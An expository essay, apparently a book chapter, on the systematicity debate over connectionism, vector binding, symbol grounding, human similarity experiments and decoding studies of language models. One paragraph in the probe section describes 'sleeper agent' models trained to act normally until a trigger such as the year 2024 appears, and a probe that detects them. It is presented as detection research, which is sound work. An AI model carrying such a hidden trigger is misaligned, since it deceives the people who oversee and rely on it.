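Some readers take Fodor and Pylyshyn to be arguing from a more general premise, that a system can be systematic only if its complex symbols literally contain their parts. This version of the argument easily exempts networks that run symbol programs. But as Chalmers remarks, the premise assumes what connectionists dispute, so it needs its own argument.

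### Whether an absent part can cause anything

Smolensky answered the dilemma with the tensor product representation, whose tables of numbers allow exact unbinding. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin replied that recovering a part is not enough.

Under their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. Words in a written sentence meet this condition, since nobody can write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats". A definition can't be false, but one can ask why a theory of mind should need constituents of this kind.

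Their next premise, that the parts of a tensor product vector fail the test, is true. A network can hold the table for a sentence without holding the vector for "cats" in any group of units.

The controversial step is Fodor and McLaughlin's conclusion that no process in the network can respond to the parts, because something that isn't present can't cause anything. At best, the vector represents a structure without having one, as the word "triangle" represents a three-sided shape without having three sides.

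An absent object has no effects, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can respond to the difference that "cats" makes to the table without a separate copy of "cats". With the earlier fillers a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1) and the new roles r1 = (2, 1) and r2 = (1, 1), putting a in the first role and b in the second gives the table [[5, 4], [5, 3]]. Neither filler appears in it as a row or a column, yet swapping the fillers changes the table to [[7, 4], [4, 3]].

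A single rule turns the first table into the second. It keeps the right-hand column and replaces the left-hand column with three times the right-hand column minus the left-hand one, which gives 3 × (4, 3) − (5, 5) = (7, 4). The rule works for any two fillers, including ones new to the system, because the left-hand column is always 2a + b and the right-hand column is always a + b, and 3(a + b) − (2a + b) = a + 2b. The rule is a linear map, so one layer of a network can apply it, and it never computes a or b.

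Systematicity requires only that the output depend on each filler in the way its role dictates, and here it does, even if, as Fodor and McLaughlin could insist, the whole table and not the filler causes the result. Changing the filler *a* changes the table, which changes the output exactly as swapping the new fillers should. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), points out that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that such a process is impossible. They ask, in effect, how else a process could respond to structure, and treat it as obvious that there is no other way.

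### Parts that exist only as a procedure

The distinction between concatenative and functional composition was already in print when Fodor and McLaughlin wrote. Concatenative composition keeps the parts intact inside the whole. Functional composition, as van Gelder (1989) set it out in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, requires reliable procedures for both building the whole and taking it apart again.

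Van Gelder's example comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who assigned a number to every formula. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the statement P has the number 5. The number for "not P" is then 2³ × 3⁵, or 1,944. This number divides evenly by 2 exactly three times and then by 3 exactly five times, which recovers the formula's parts, 3 and 5. Neither numeral occurs in "1944", however. Van Gelder notes that every printed 5 has a flat top, which nothing in "1944" has.

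This explains why classical theorists care about literal containment. A machine can easily detect a shape, so if the parts of a symbol are shapes inside it, it is clear how the machine responds to them. Anyone who gives up containment must explain the mechanism another way. According to van Gelder, classical theorists are betting that nobody will manage to do so. The dispute is therefore partly about engineering, and an example of such a mechanism can settle that part.

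Van Gelder's demand for reliable procedures also rules out some vectors. If a system's resonator network gets stuck before finding the factors of a product, the system has no dependable way to take that product apart. The product then isn't compositional for that system by his standard, even though it contains all the information about its parts.

### Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences

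Chalmers reported an example of the kind that the classical theorist expected not to see in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990). The task was to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John", working only on compressed vectors.

He made the vectors with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network invented by Jordan Pollack. The network takes in three items of 13 numbers each, compresses the 39 numbers into a middle layer of 13, and learns to reproduce the original 39 as output. The pattern in the middle layer is the code for all three items. Because this code is the same size as one item, it can be used as an item in a larger structure. Each word starts as a one-hot vector. "John loves Michael" takes one round of compression, while the passive sentence takes three because "is loved" and "by John" are compressed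 first.

Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The RAAM learned to encode and correctly decode all 250. Chalmers then used 75 active-passive pairs to train a second network, with 13 inputs, 13 middle units and 13 outputs, to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive. For each of the remaining 50 active sentences, the RAAM decoded the second network's output into the correct passive sentence. A network trained to turn passive into active also got every test sentence right.

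A table of memorised answers would have failed on new sentences, so the network must have learned something about their form, though it is less clear how much. With 75 of the 125 sentences in training, each name would have appeared about 15 times as subject and 15 times as object. The test sentences therefore combined words in new ways but put no word in an unfamiliar position. A person who learns a new name as the object of one sentence can immediately use it as the subject of another, and the experiment didn't test whether the network could do this.

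The compression network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers found that it generalised poorly when trained on only a random sample. The paper attributes this to the one-hot coding of words rather than to the RAAM design, and reports perfect generalisation on his original sentences with a different word coding.

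Chalmers says that this is not a model of how people learn, since people can master the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. He wanted to show that a trained network can operate directly on compressed structure. A perfect score does not fully show this, because the second network might have separated the words in its own middle layer. The swap rule for tensor products does not have this problem, because every step is visible. Together, the two cases make it very hard to maintain that only literal parts can guide a process.

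Lecture notes on the method, *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, describe a similar task, turning "X chase Y" into "Y flee X". They also describe a network that reads all the words out of a sentence vector at once rather than one by one. After training on the vectors of 50 sentences, the network got every word right in 81% of another 50. When it made a mistake, it usually substituted a noun for a noun or a verb for a verb, preserving the word's grammatical type but losing its identity.

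### Possible or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin anticipated that someone might build a network that used structure without making the parts explicit. They thought it would still fail to explain, in a 
passage that Chalmers quotes, "how it could be a law that cognitive capacities are systematic". A designer can wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John". But the designer could equally well tie "John loves Mary" to an unrelated thought, such as one about the last of the Mohicans, because nothing about networks as such favours the sensible wiring.

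Chalmers calls this a red herring. A brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, yet systematicity can still be a law about people. The relevant comparison is with other ways the same creature might have developed. A complete theory must identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain why normal development produces networks with that property. In 1993 he thought connectionists had done only the first.

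Symbol systems face the same difficulty. A programmer can write a grammar that allows only names beginning with J as subjects. A system with that grammar could represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", even though its symbols literally contain their parts. To explain why minds are systematic, the classical theorist must therefore also explain why they have a sensible grammar, and containment doesn't help explain that.

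Recent work has begun to fill in the missing account of development. Griffiths and colleagues report that training on perfectly systematic data does not by itself make a network generalise systematically, which supports the old criticism on this point. Even small networks become much more systematic through meta-learning, in which they work through a long series of small learning problems that each require combining familiar pieces in new ways. Large language models may get similar practice from the variety of their training text. But both kinds of network learn from material that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a child could become systematic in the same way.

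### The language of thought without literal containment

Aydede accepts for the sake of argument that networks can use structure without containing parts. He argues that such networks would still have a language of thought, a conclusion that neither side wanted.

Aydede starts from propositional logic, which doesn't depend on any particular notation. It requires that basic statements be distinct, that different inputs to an operation such as "and" give different results, and that there be a procedure for recovering the inputs and the operation from the result. The usual notation meets these conditions by writing the parts next to each other. Gödel's numbers meet them by multiplication, and a vector that decodes uniquely can meet them too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own two requirements cover structure and processes that respond to it, but not the physical arrangement of the parts. Aydede argues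 that if a network meets both requirements, its vectors have real syntactic structure, and it belongs to the classical family as a new and possibly exciting member.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "classical" means. If it means literal containment, Chalmers's network counts against the claim that only classical systems can process structure, but if it means meeting the two demands, the network is a small language of thought. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Eric Lormand agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but maintains that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses Smolensky's method to argue that networks can be systematic without a classical architecture. Who is right matters little to the question of lost meaning, since on either definition the structure is in the vector and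 can affect later processing.

McLaughlin continued to defend the original challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009), which argues that thought is systematic, against critics who had denied it, and that any rival to the language of thought must explain why. The best current case for the theory relies less on systematicity alone. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum describe a language of thought by six properties of its representations: separable parts, fillers that stay the same from role to role, a division into predicates and arguments, logical operators such as "not" and "or", abstract content, and a form that many different kinds of inference can use. They argue that these properties occur together in human perception, in infants and animals, and in quick unreflective reasoning, as we would expect if there were a language of thought.

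This version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on networks being incapable of anything. It also distinguishes between some vector methods that people in the older debate grouped together. In a tensor product, "cats" contributes the same filler vector whether it is subject or object, and subtracting one bound pair leaves the others unchanged, so the parts are separable and independent of their roles. A RAAM guarantees neither property. For Chalmers, the most important feature of distributed codes is that no fixed pattern always and only represents a given concept. If the human mind has the six properties, that would be some evidence against codes like the RAAM's, but none against tensor products.

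Griffiths and colleagues think the behavioural evidence for symbols is now much weaker, because neural networks combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples in ways that theorists once attributed to symbols alone. People also depart from strict rules when they judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion, as language models do. The paper instead uses symbols to describe the problem a mind has to solve, much as aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. A network might solve the problem by approximating symbols without using any, or it might contain them, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

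Gemma Boleda sees less conflict between the two traditions, and her 2025 position paper describes language models as a synthesis of them. Networks can hold nearly discrete categories as well as graded ones, and she argues that models trained on language use both, with much of their grammatical knowledge close to the discrete end. If she is right, "symbol or vector?" is a poor question to ask about a whole system, because the answer can differ from one piece of knowledge to the next.

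### What ties a vector to the world

A representation's structure doesn't determine what it is about. If we swapped two names in a codebook, every argument about parts and causes would still hold. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared symbolic programs to someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

Harnad proposed a hybrid solution. Basic symbols would get their meaning from learned detectors that pick out things such as horses and stripes from sensory input, and other symbols would get theirs by combining the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight. He suggested neural networks as the natural way to learn the detectors, so turning things into vectors was part of the solution in the paper that named the problem.

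Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, gives decoding a larger role. In *Neural Engineering* (2003), which he wrote with Charles Anderson, encoding and decoding together define a neural representation. Encoding is how the cells' activity depends on something, and decoding is a way to estimate that thing from the activity. For example, two cells might track how far the eyes have turned to the right. One fires 50 times a second plus once for every degree, and the other 50 times minus once for every degree. At ten degrees they fire 60 and 40 times a second, and half the difference is 10, the angle. A decoder that took half the sum instead would get 50 at every angle, so it couldn't recover the angle.

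The brain can do this subtraction itself. If the two cells connect to a third with strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, the third cell receives the decoded angle as its input. This answers the objection that only an engineer who already knows the code can recover the meaning, at least where the system's own connections do the decoding.

In his philosophical work, Eliasmith adds that a neural state is about whatever its activity depends on most strongly across all conditions. On this view, a pattern that dogs reliably produce is about dogs, whatever name a codebook gives it. The theory works well for an animal with eyes. But in a network that has received only text, the strongest dependence may be on the word "dogs" rather than the animals, so the theory might assign its vectors the wrong meaning.

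The opposite approach looks for meaning inside the system. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argued that a vector gets its meaning from what it does to other vectors. The underlying idea is that one system can take on the meanings of another by behaving in a parallel way. They call this Church encoding, after the logician Alonzo Church, who showed how to represent whole numbers using only functions.

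Their main example is a computer that has whole numbers but no fractions. A programmer can store a/b as the pair (a, b), add (a, b) and (c, d) to get (ad + cb, bd), and multiply them to get (ac, bd). Adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (5, 6), just as 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Nothing in the pair marks the first number as the numerator. Piantadosi and colleagues say it is the numerator because of how addition and multiplication use the two numbers. Many human concepts plausibly work like this. People know what a postage stamp is largely through its connections to letters, payment and delivery.

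The example also shows a limit of this kind of meaning, because the same program, with every step unchanged, can be about adding fractions or about combining resistors. Suppose someone reads the pairs upside down, so that (1, 2) is 2 and (1, 3) is 3. Multiplication still comes out right, because (1, 6) now reads as 6. The rule for addition gives (5, 6), which reads as 6/5 rather than 5. This rules out the upside-down reading only for someone who already knows that the rule stands for addition. The rule could instead stand for combining resistors in parallel, since a 2-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor wired that way have a combined resistance of 6/5 ohms.

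Adding more roles would rule out more interpretations. If a system also represents purring and barking, swapping "cats" and "dogs" disrupts its internal relations unless purring and barking are swapped too. But a thorough enough swap always preserves every internal relation. The mathematician Max Newman made essentially this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Internal roles can determine how the parts of a system relate to one another, but something else has to connect the system to actual cats and dogs.

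Piantadosi and colleagues do allow for outside connections. They cite work in which GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, judged similarities between colours, pitches and tastes much as people do. Its colour judgements formed the same circle as the human ones. By the argument from resistors, this match in structure does not show that the model's vectors are about colours. Piantadosi and colleagues see more promise in systems such as CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures to place images and text in one vector space. Training connects a caption's vector to pictures of the thing the caption names.

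Church encoding shows that vectors can take on any role that symbols can play in a computation, because very simple systems can imitate any other. A symbolic program can also simulate a network, so Piantadosi and colleagues rest their case for vectors largely on what vectors do easily, such as placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. In this respect, arbitrary symbols leave out something that vectors keep, since the shapes of the words "robin" and "penguin" don't show which is the more typical bird.

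Vector methods can lose this advantage too. The random codebooks of vector symbolic architectures keep words far apart so that unbinding works reliably, but this means "robin" is no closer to "bird" than to "carburettor". Learned vectors keep similar things close together, which makes them easier to confuse. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest storing one vector per concept and transforming it differently for each task, but they list the conflict between similarity and reliable unbinding as an unsolved problem.

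None of these theories implies that a written symbol loses its meaning when it becomes a vector. But many people know what the word "cats" stands for, and if an engineer replaces it with a vector and throws away the codebook, those people can't tell what the vector stands for. Discrete symbols can become unreadable too. The signs of Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, survive on clay tablets, but nobody can read them.

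## Experiments with people: whether binding hides what things share

In the language of thought that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum describe, a filler stays the same whatever role it takes. Four cognitive scientists, Keith Holyoak, John Hummel, Leonidas Doumas and Andrea Martin, argue that binding by multiplication breaks this rule. They accept that unbinding can recover a filler, but they object that two bound vectors can look unrelated even when they share a role or filler, so a system that works with bound vectors will miss the connection. If human minds bound ideas this way, people should miss it too, which experiments can test.

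### The objection from similarity

Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, require binding to be independent of the things it binds. Their example is the formula loves(John, Mary), in which position shows who loves whom and the name "John" is the same in either position. They think human reasoning depends on this independence. Someone who hears that John loves Mary and Mary loves George can guess that John is jealous of George, and can make the same guess about any three people related in this way.

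The usual measure of similarity here is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Let cactus be (1, 2) and penguin (2, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the code treats them as having nothing in common. Let fuzzy, the role, be (3, 1). The outer products are then

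fuzzy cactus = [[3, 1], [6, 2]]

fuzzy penguin = [[6, 2], [−3, −1]].

Multiplying these tables position by position and adding the results gives 18 + 2 − 18 − 2 = 0. By this measure, the two phrases also have nothing in common, although both describe something fuzzy.

This holds for any numbers. Each term in the sum multiplies two numbers from the fillers by two numbers from the roles, so the sum splits into (filler · filler) × (role · role). The cosine of two bound pairs is therefore the cosine of their fillers times the cosine of their roles. When the role is the same, the second factor is 1 and the pairs are exactly as similar as their fillers. When the filler is the same but the roles are unrelated, the cosine is 0, so "John runs" has no overlap with "John eats".

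This affects networks that learn from examples. If a unit has learned to respond to fuzzy cactus, with connection strengths that match the first table, its response to fuzzy penguin is the dot product of the two tables. That product is zero, so nothing the unit learned about fuzziness from cacti carries over to penguins.

Methods that keep the bound vector small have the same property. In multiply-add-permute, multiplying two vectors by the same string of +1s and −1s leaves their similarity unchanged. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) counts this as a merit of binding, because if "oval" is similar to "circle", then "red oval" will be similar to "red circle". However, the fact that both are red adds nothing to their similarity.

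### Fuzzy cacti and fuzzy penguins

Hummel restated the objection in 2011, and Martin and Doumas (2019) tested it with a simulation and two behavioural experiments in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*. In the simulation, the similarity of the tensor products for "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin" depended on the similarity of cactus and penguin, which was close to zero. People, by contrast, judged things that shared a role to be similar, even when they judged the same things to be dissimilar in isolation. Martin and Doumas conclude that a neural system that binds with tensor products cannot approximate how the human mind represents combined meanings.

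They tested whether the mind binds a role to a filler by multiplying their vectors or by adding them. If it multiplies, putting "fuzzy" before both nouns should not change their similarity. If it adds vectors of the same length that occupy separate groups of units, the similarity of the phrases is the average of the role similarity and the filler similarity, which for the cactus and the penguin is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. People's judgements clearly fit addition better on this point.

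But the model that fails treats "fuzzy" as the role and "cactus" as the filler, stores only their product, and compares phrases by the cosine between their whole products. Dropping any one of these three assumptions can remove the conflict.

In *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics*, Lewis (2024) binds "fluffy" to an adjective role and "cat" to a noun role, then adds the two tensor products, as Smolensky did for sentences. If cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.5, fluffy cats and fluffy dogs have a similarity of 0.75. The similarity of the fuzzy cactus and fuzzy penguin rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as with addition. Because this scheme does all its binding with tensor products, people's judgements can't rule out tensor products in general.

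The second assumption is also optional. In 1993, Tony Plate had already shown in *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations* how to encode structures so that the dot product of two whole vectors reflects what their structures have in common. A simple way to get some of this benefit is to store an unbound copy of "fuzzy" alongside the bound pair. The copy makes the vectors for all fuzzy things somewhat similar, while the bound pair still records what is fuzzy.

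As for the third, a system can unbind before it compares. Unbinding fuzzy cactus with the vector for cactus gives (15, 5), which is five times the vector for fuzzy, and unbinding fuzzy penguin with the vector for penguin gives the same result. A system can even find the shared role without knowing the nouns, because fuzzy is (3, 1) and so the first column is three times the second in both tables. The cosine doesn't detect this pattern, but a network with one more layer of processing could.

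Holyoak and Hummel anticipated a reply of this kind, that the tensor only has to record which filler goes with which role, and similarity can be read from the original vectors. The first of their two answers is that tensors inevitably have similarities of their own, which are sometimes badly wrong. If two roles are exact opposites and so are their fillers, the minus signs cancel and the two bound pairs are identical. This is a real defect, but a scheme with linearly independent roles avoids it, since a vector and its opposite are not linearly independent.

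Their second answer is that even the original vectors change with the role. They have in mind a three-way table of loves × lover × beloved, in which one group of units represents John as the lover and a different group represents him as the beloved. This answer doesn't apply to Smolensky's sum of pairs, which uses the same vector for John in both roles.

Overlapping vectors help less than one might expect. Cacti and penguins are both alive, so a learned code might give their vectors a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying both vectors by the one for "fuzzy" would leave that similarity at 0.2, whereas people judge fuzzy cacti and fuzzy penguins to be more alike than cacti and penguins. Overlap between roles is more useful. If the vectors for subject and object have a similarity of 0.5, so do "cats as subject" and "cats as object", though unbinding becomes more sensitive to noise.

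The cosine test may have little to do with symbols. In the readable layout with one-hot roles, which *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls instance slots, "cats" looks the same in every column. Yet "cats" in the first column and "cats" in the second have a cosine of zero because they occupy different positions. Comparing the written formulas loves(John, Mary) and loves(Mary, John) position by position would also miss that they contain the same names. People see that the names are the same because they can compare the contents of different positions, and a network needs some way of doing that too.

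### Tying things together by timing

Holyoak and Hummel wanted a label that shows which units belong together and is separate from whatever identifies John or the lover. The only label they found plausible for a brain was time. To represent "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in step with the units for the lover, and the units for Mary fire in step with those for the beloved, while the two groups fire out of step with each other. "Mary loves John" uses the same units but swaps the pairings. John's pattern never changes, so anything the network has learned about him stays available.

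DORA, a model that Doumas and colleagues built to explain how children learn relations, binds a role to its filler by firing them in sequence. *Modelling Compositionality and Structure Dependence in Natural Language* (2020) describes how DORA represents a cup as the larger of two things. The unit for "larger" fires, and the unit for "cup" fires immediately afterwards. An inhibitor shuts each unit down once its activity passes a threshold. The model runs the whole sequence more than once to make the binding more robust.

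At any one moment, binding by synchrony is vector addition, so, like a plain sum of word vectors, it doesn't show which items go together. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* considers an animal that sees two offers, each with a position and a value. If its neurons add a response to each position and a response to each value, swapping the values between the positions gives the same total. Similarly, the average activity over a whole cycle is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the timing has to carry all the information about binding.

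Timing patterns also disappear when the neurons stop firing. Holyoak and Hummel therefore need a second, static code for long-term memory, and they accept that it may give each combination of role and filler its own units or pattern, much as a tensor product does. Their theory allows such codes only in long-term memory and uses timing for whatever a person is thinking about now.

Addition also fails, in the opposite way from multiplication, because it makes phrases that share a word more similar even when they shouldn't be. Lewis points out that a bright light and a bright student are no more alike than a light and a student, but addition would raise their similarity as much as it does for the fuzzy cactus and fuzzy penguin. Giving the two senses of "bright" separate vectors would fix that example, but it is harder to say how many senses "open" has in "opened the book" and "opened the jar".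 Lewis prefers to treat an adjective as a matrix that transforms the noun's vector. A suitable matrix for "pet" can move "fish" towards "goldfish" while leaving "dog" and "cat" almost unchanged, which neither a fixed sum nor a fixed product can do.

Evidence from brains is mixed. Holyoak and Hummel cite recordings of synchronised firing in the visual and frontal cortex, but neuroscientists still dispute whether synchrony does the binding or only accompanies it. In *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, from 2017, DORA processed sentences and produced rhythms like those in the cortex of people listening to the same sentences. This makes it more credible that the brain binds by timing, but any system that finishes one phrase before starting the next might show a rhythm at the phrase rate, however it binds the words within each phrase.

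Other findings look more like multiplication. Ciapparelli and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains as they read compound words, and found that activity in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language, best matched a symmetric intersection of the features of each compound's two parts. An intersection keeps only the features that both parts have, as multiplying feature by feature does. The region showed this pattern even when the task didn't require people to think about meaning. But compounds have no explicit roles such as subject and object, so the result doesn't show that the brain uses tensor products for sentences.

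The study of animals choosing between offers suggests a compromise between binding and similarity. The monkeys' brains represented value along partly different directions for offers on the left and on the right. The difference ties each value to its side, and the overlap preserves what equal values have in common. Letting role vectors overlap has the same effect, which shows that binding and similarity can trade off by degrees.

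### What a similarity judgement measures

When someone rates a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin as similar, the rating depends on what the mind stores, what it retrieves and how it compares the two. Many storage formats fit the same ratings. For example, rotating every vector in a model changes the numbers but not the cosines. A person who reads "fuzzy" twice may also notice the repeated word, which would raise the rating under almost any theory of storage. The ratings do rule out theories on which people have no access to the shared role, but a tensor product with an unbinding step allows that access.

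Measured similarity also depends on the task. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compared eight ways of measuring similarity between pictures, including ratings, sorting into piles, picking the odd one out and speeded visual search, with 100 online participants for each. The tasks fell into three types that measured different things, and one type measured mainly visual features. A model's cosine similarities might therefore match people's responses on one task but not on another.

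People's mistakes can be more informative than their ratings, because mistakes leave less room for a deliberate strategy. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, participants watched a rapid stream of photographs and responded only to one target, such as a phone in a basket. They were more likely to respond by mistake to a knife in a cup than to a marker on top of a bin. None of these objects appeared in the target, so the shared relation, one thing inside another, seems to have caused the error. Participants made this error quickly and against their own interest, so it is hard to explain as a considered judgement about the meaning of a word.

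This is better evidence that people represent a relation separately from the objects in it, and it is hard to explain with a code that stores only products of objects and roles. If phones are unrelated to knives, and baskets to cups, then under such a code the knife in the cup should be no easier to confuse with the target than the marker on the bin is. Adding one more bound pair to the sum, with "containment" as the filler and "type of relation" as the role, would produce the confusion. Binding by timing would also produce it, because the same units for "inside" would fire for both pictures.

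Memory limits don't distinguish between the theories either. *Structured sequence processing and combinatorial binding* points out that Plate's compressed vectors get worse with each repeated binding, and that people also struggle to hold or understand deeply nested sentences. But a timing code is limited too, because only so many groups of neurons can take turns before the first group has to fire again. An experiment would need to test a case where the two theories predict different errors. For example, it could test whether people who lose track of a sentence tend to swap its words between roles or replace them with similar words.

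## Decoding studies: reading concepts out of trained models

A trained language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors aren't labeled with what they represent, so in decoding studies, researchers try to work out what information they hold. Some researchers test for a concept they picked in advance, while others use an algorithm to produce a list of concepts.

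### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a concept picked in advance. It computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the internal vector, W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as "past tense, 90% likely". To build a probe for tense, a researcher collects internal vectors from sentences labelled past or present, and a training program adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels. The language model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tries the probe on new sentences.

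A linear probe could recover the first letter from the code that turned CA, or (3, 1), into (7, 2). Adding the two stored numbers and dividing by three gives 3, the number for C, and the same rule works for any pair. In the formula, W is (1/3, 1/3) and b is 0. A linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum of the numbers reveals, so when one fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

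Probes can work well as detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes a 2024 test by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The researchers averaged the internal vectors for a few exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for exchanges in which it answers "no". Given one triggered prompt and one normal prompt, the resulting direction would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. The examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

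### Whether a vector determines the text

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts give different vectors, which suggests that a decoder could in principle find much more than tense. They consider the distance between the final vectors of two prompts as the model's parameters vary. Because the model consists of very smooth functions, this distance is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set so thin that a random setting has no chance of landing on it. A single setting that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case. If the prompts first differ at the third word, for example, a model that attends only to that word will give them different vectors. Finally, they show that training can't push randomly chosen parameters onto the thin set.

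Two vectors can differ and still be too close to tell apart in practice, so the distances matter too. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest final-layer vectors in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 0.62 apart, far above Nikolaou and colleagues' collision threshold of 0.000001. Their recovery algorithm tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without a mistake, taking 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. The algorithm also made no mistakes on two larger models whose parameters were stored in only four bits each.

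Rounding the internal vectors themselves does more damage. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with eight bits per number, but a modest number with four bits, mostly in the deeper layers. For very long prompts, collisions must exist even at ordinary precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, as in Llama 3.1 8B, holds 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors. But almost all of those prompts are gibberish, so two meaningful texts may never collide.

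Later work has extended the theory and looked for faster decoders. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it to the model's output, the list of probabilities for the next token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses gradients to search for the text, starting from the last layer's vectors at every position. It treats it as settled that there is a single right answer, and sees the amount of computation needed to find it as the remaining problem.

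These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models erase their input. They also make a successful probe less impressive, because a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the text and then compute even whether its number of letters is prime.

### Finding a property or learning it

The main criticism of probing is that a probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives every word an arbitrary label, so "cats" might always be labelled a verb and "chase" a preposition. The language model can't have represented labels invented after it was trained, so a probe that learns them must be memorising.

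Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its accuracy could come mostly from memorisation. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% is less accurate but gives better evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech.

In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels, given the vectors. This measure counts the probe's own complexity as well as its mistakes, so a probe that memorises a long list of words scores badly. It shows how easily a decoder can extract a property, which is more informative than whether it can if nearly everything about the text is extractable somehow. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for the same reason. They cite a 2025 result that a complex enough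 mapping can match almost any network, even an untrained one, to an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

A simple probe with high selectivity shows that a property is encoded in a form that a single further layer could read. Whether any layer actually reads it is a separate question about causal use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. For an internal vector x, the strength of feature i is

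f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where ReLU is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + ...

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of f_i(x)|d_i|. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. After training, people or another language model name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

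The method assumes that each concept has its own direction and that only a few concepts are active at once. In the terms used earlier, it treats the internal vector as a bundle with an unknown codebook. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space, with directions (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. Taxes at strength 2 gives the vector (−1, 1.74). Its dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1, and the rectifier turns these into 0, 2 and 0, the correct strengths. But if all three features are active at strength 1, they add up to (0, 0), the same vector as when none is active.

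In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) applied compressed sensing, a mathematical result, to this problem. If at most k of n features are active, a random code can preserve them all exactly using a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(n/k). For a million features with 100 active at a time, that is about 920 multiplied by a constant. They also showed that comparing raw vectors can make two networks with identical features look almost unrelated, because each network mixes the features differently. SAEs trained on simulated networks restored much of the match. In real vision and language models, SAE features also agreed better between models than the raw vectors did.

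The best-known demonstration on a commercial model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

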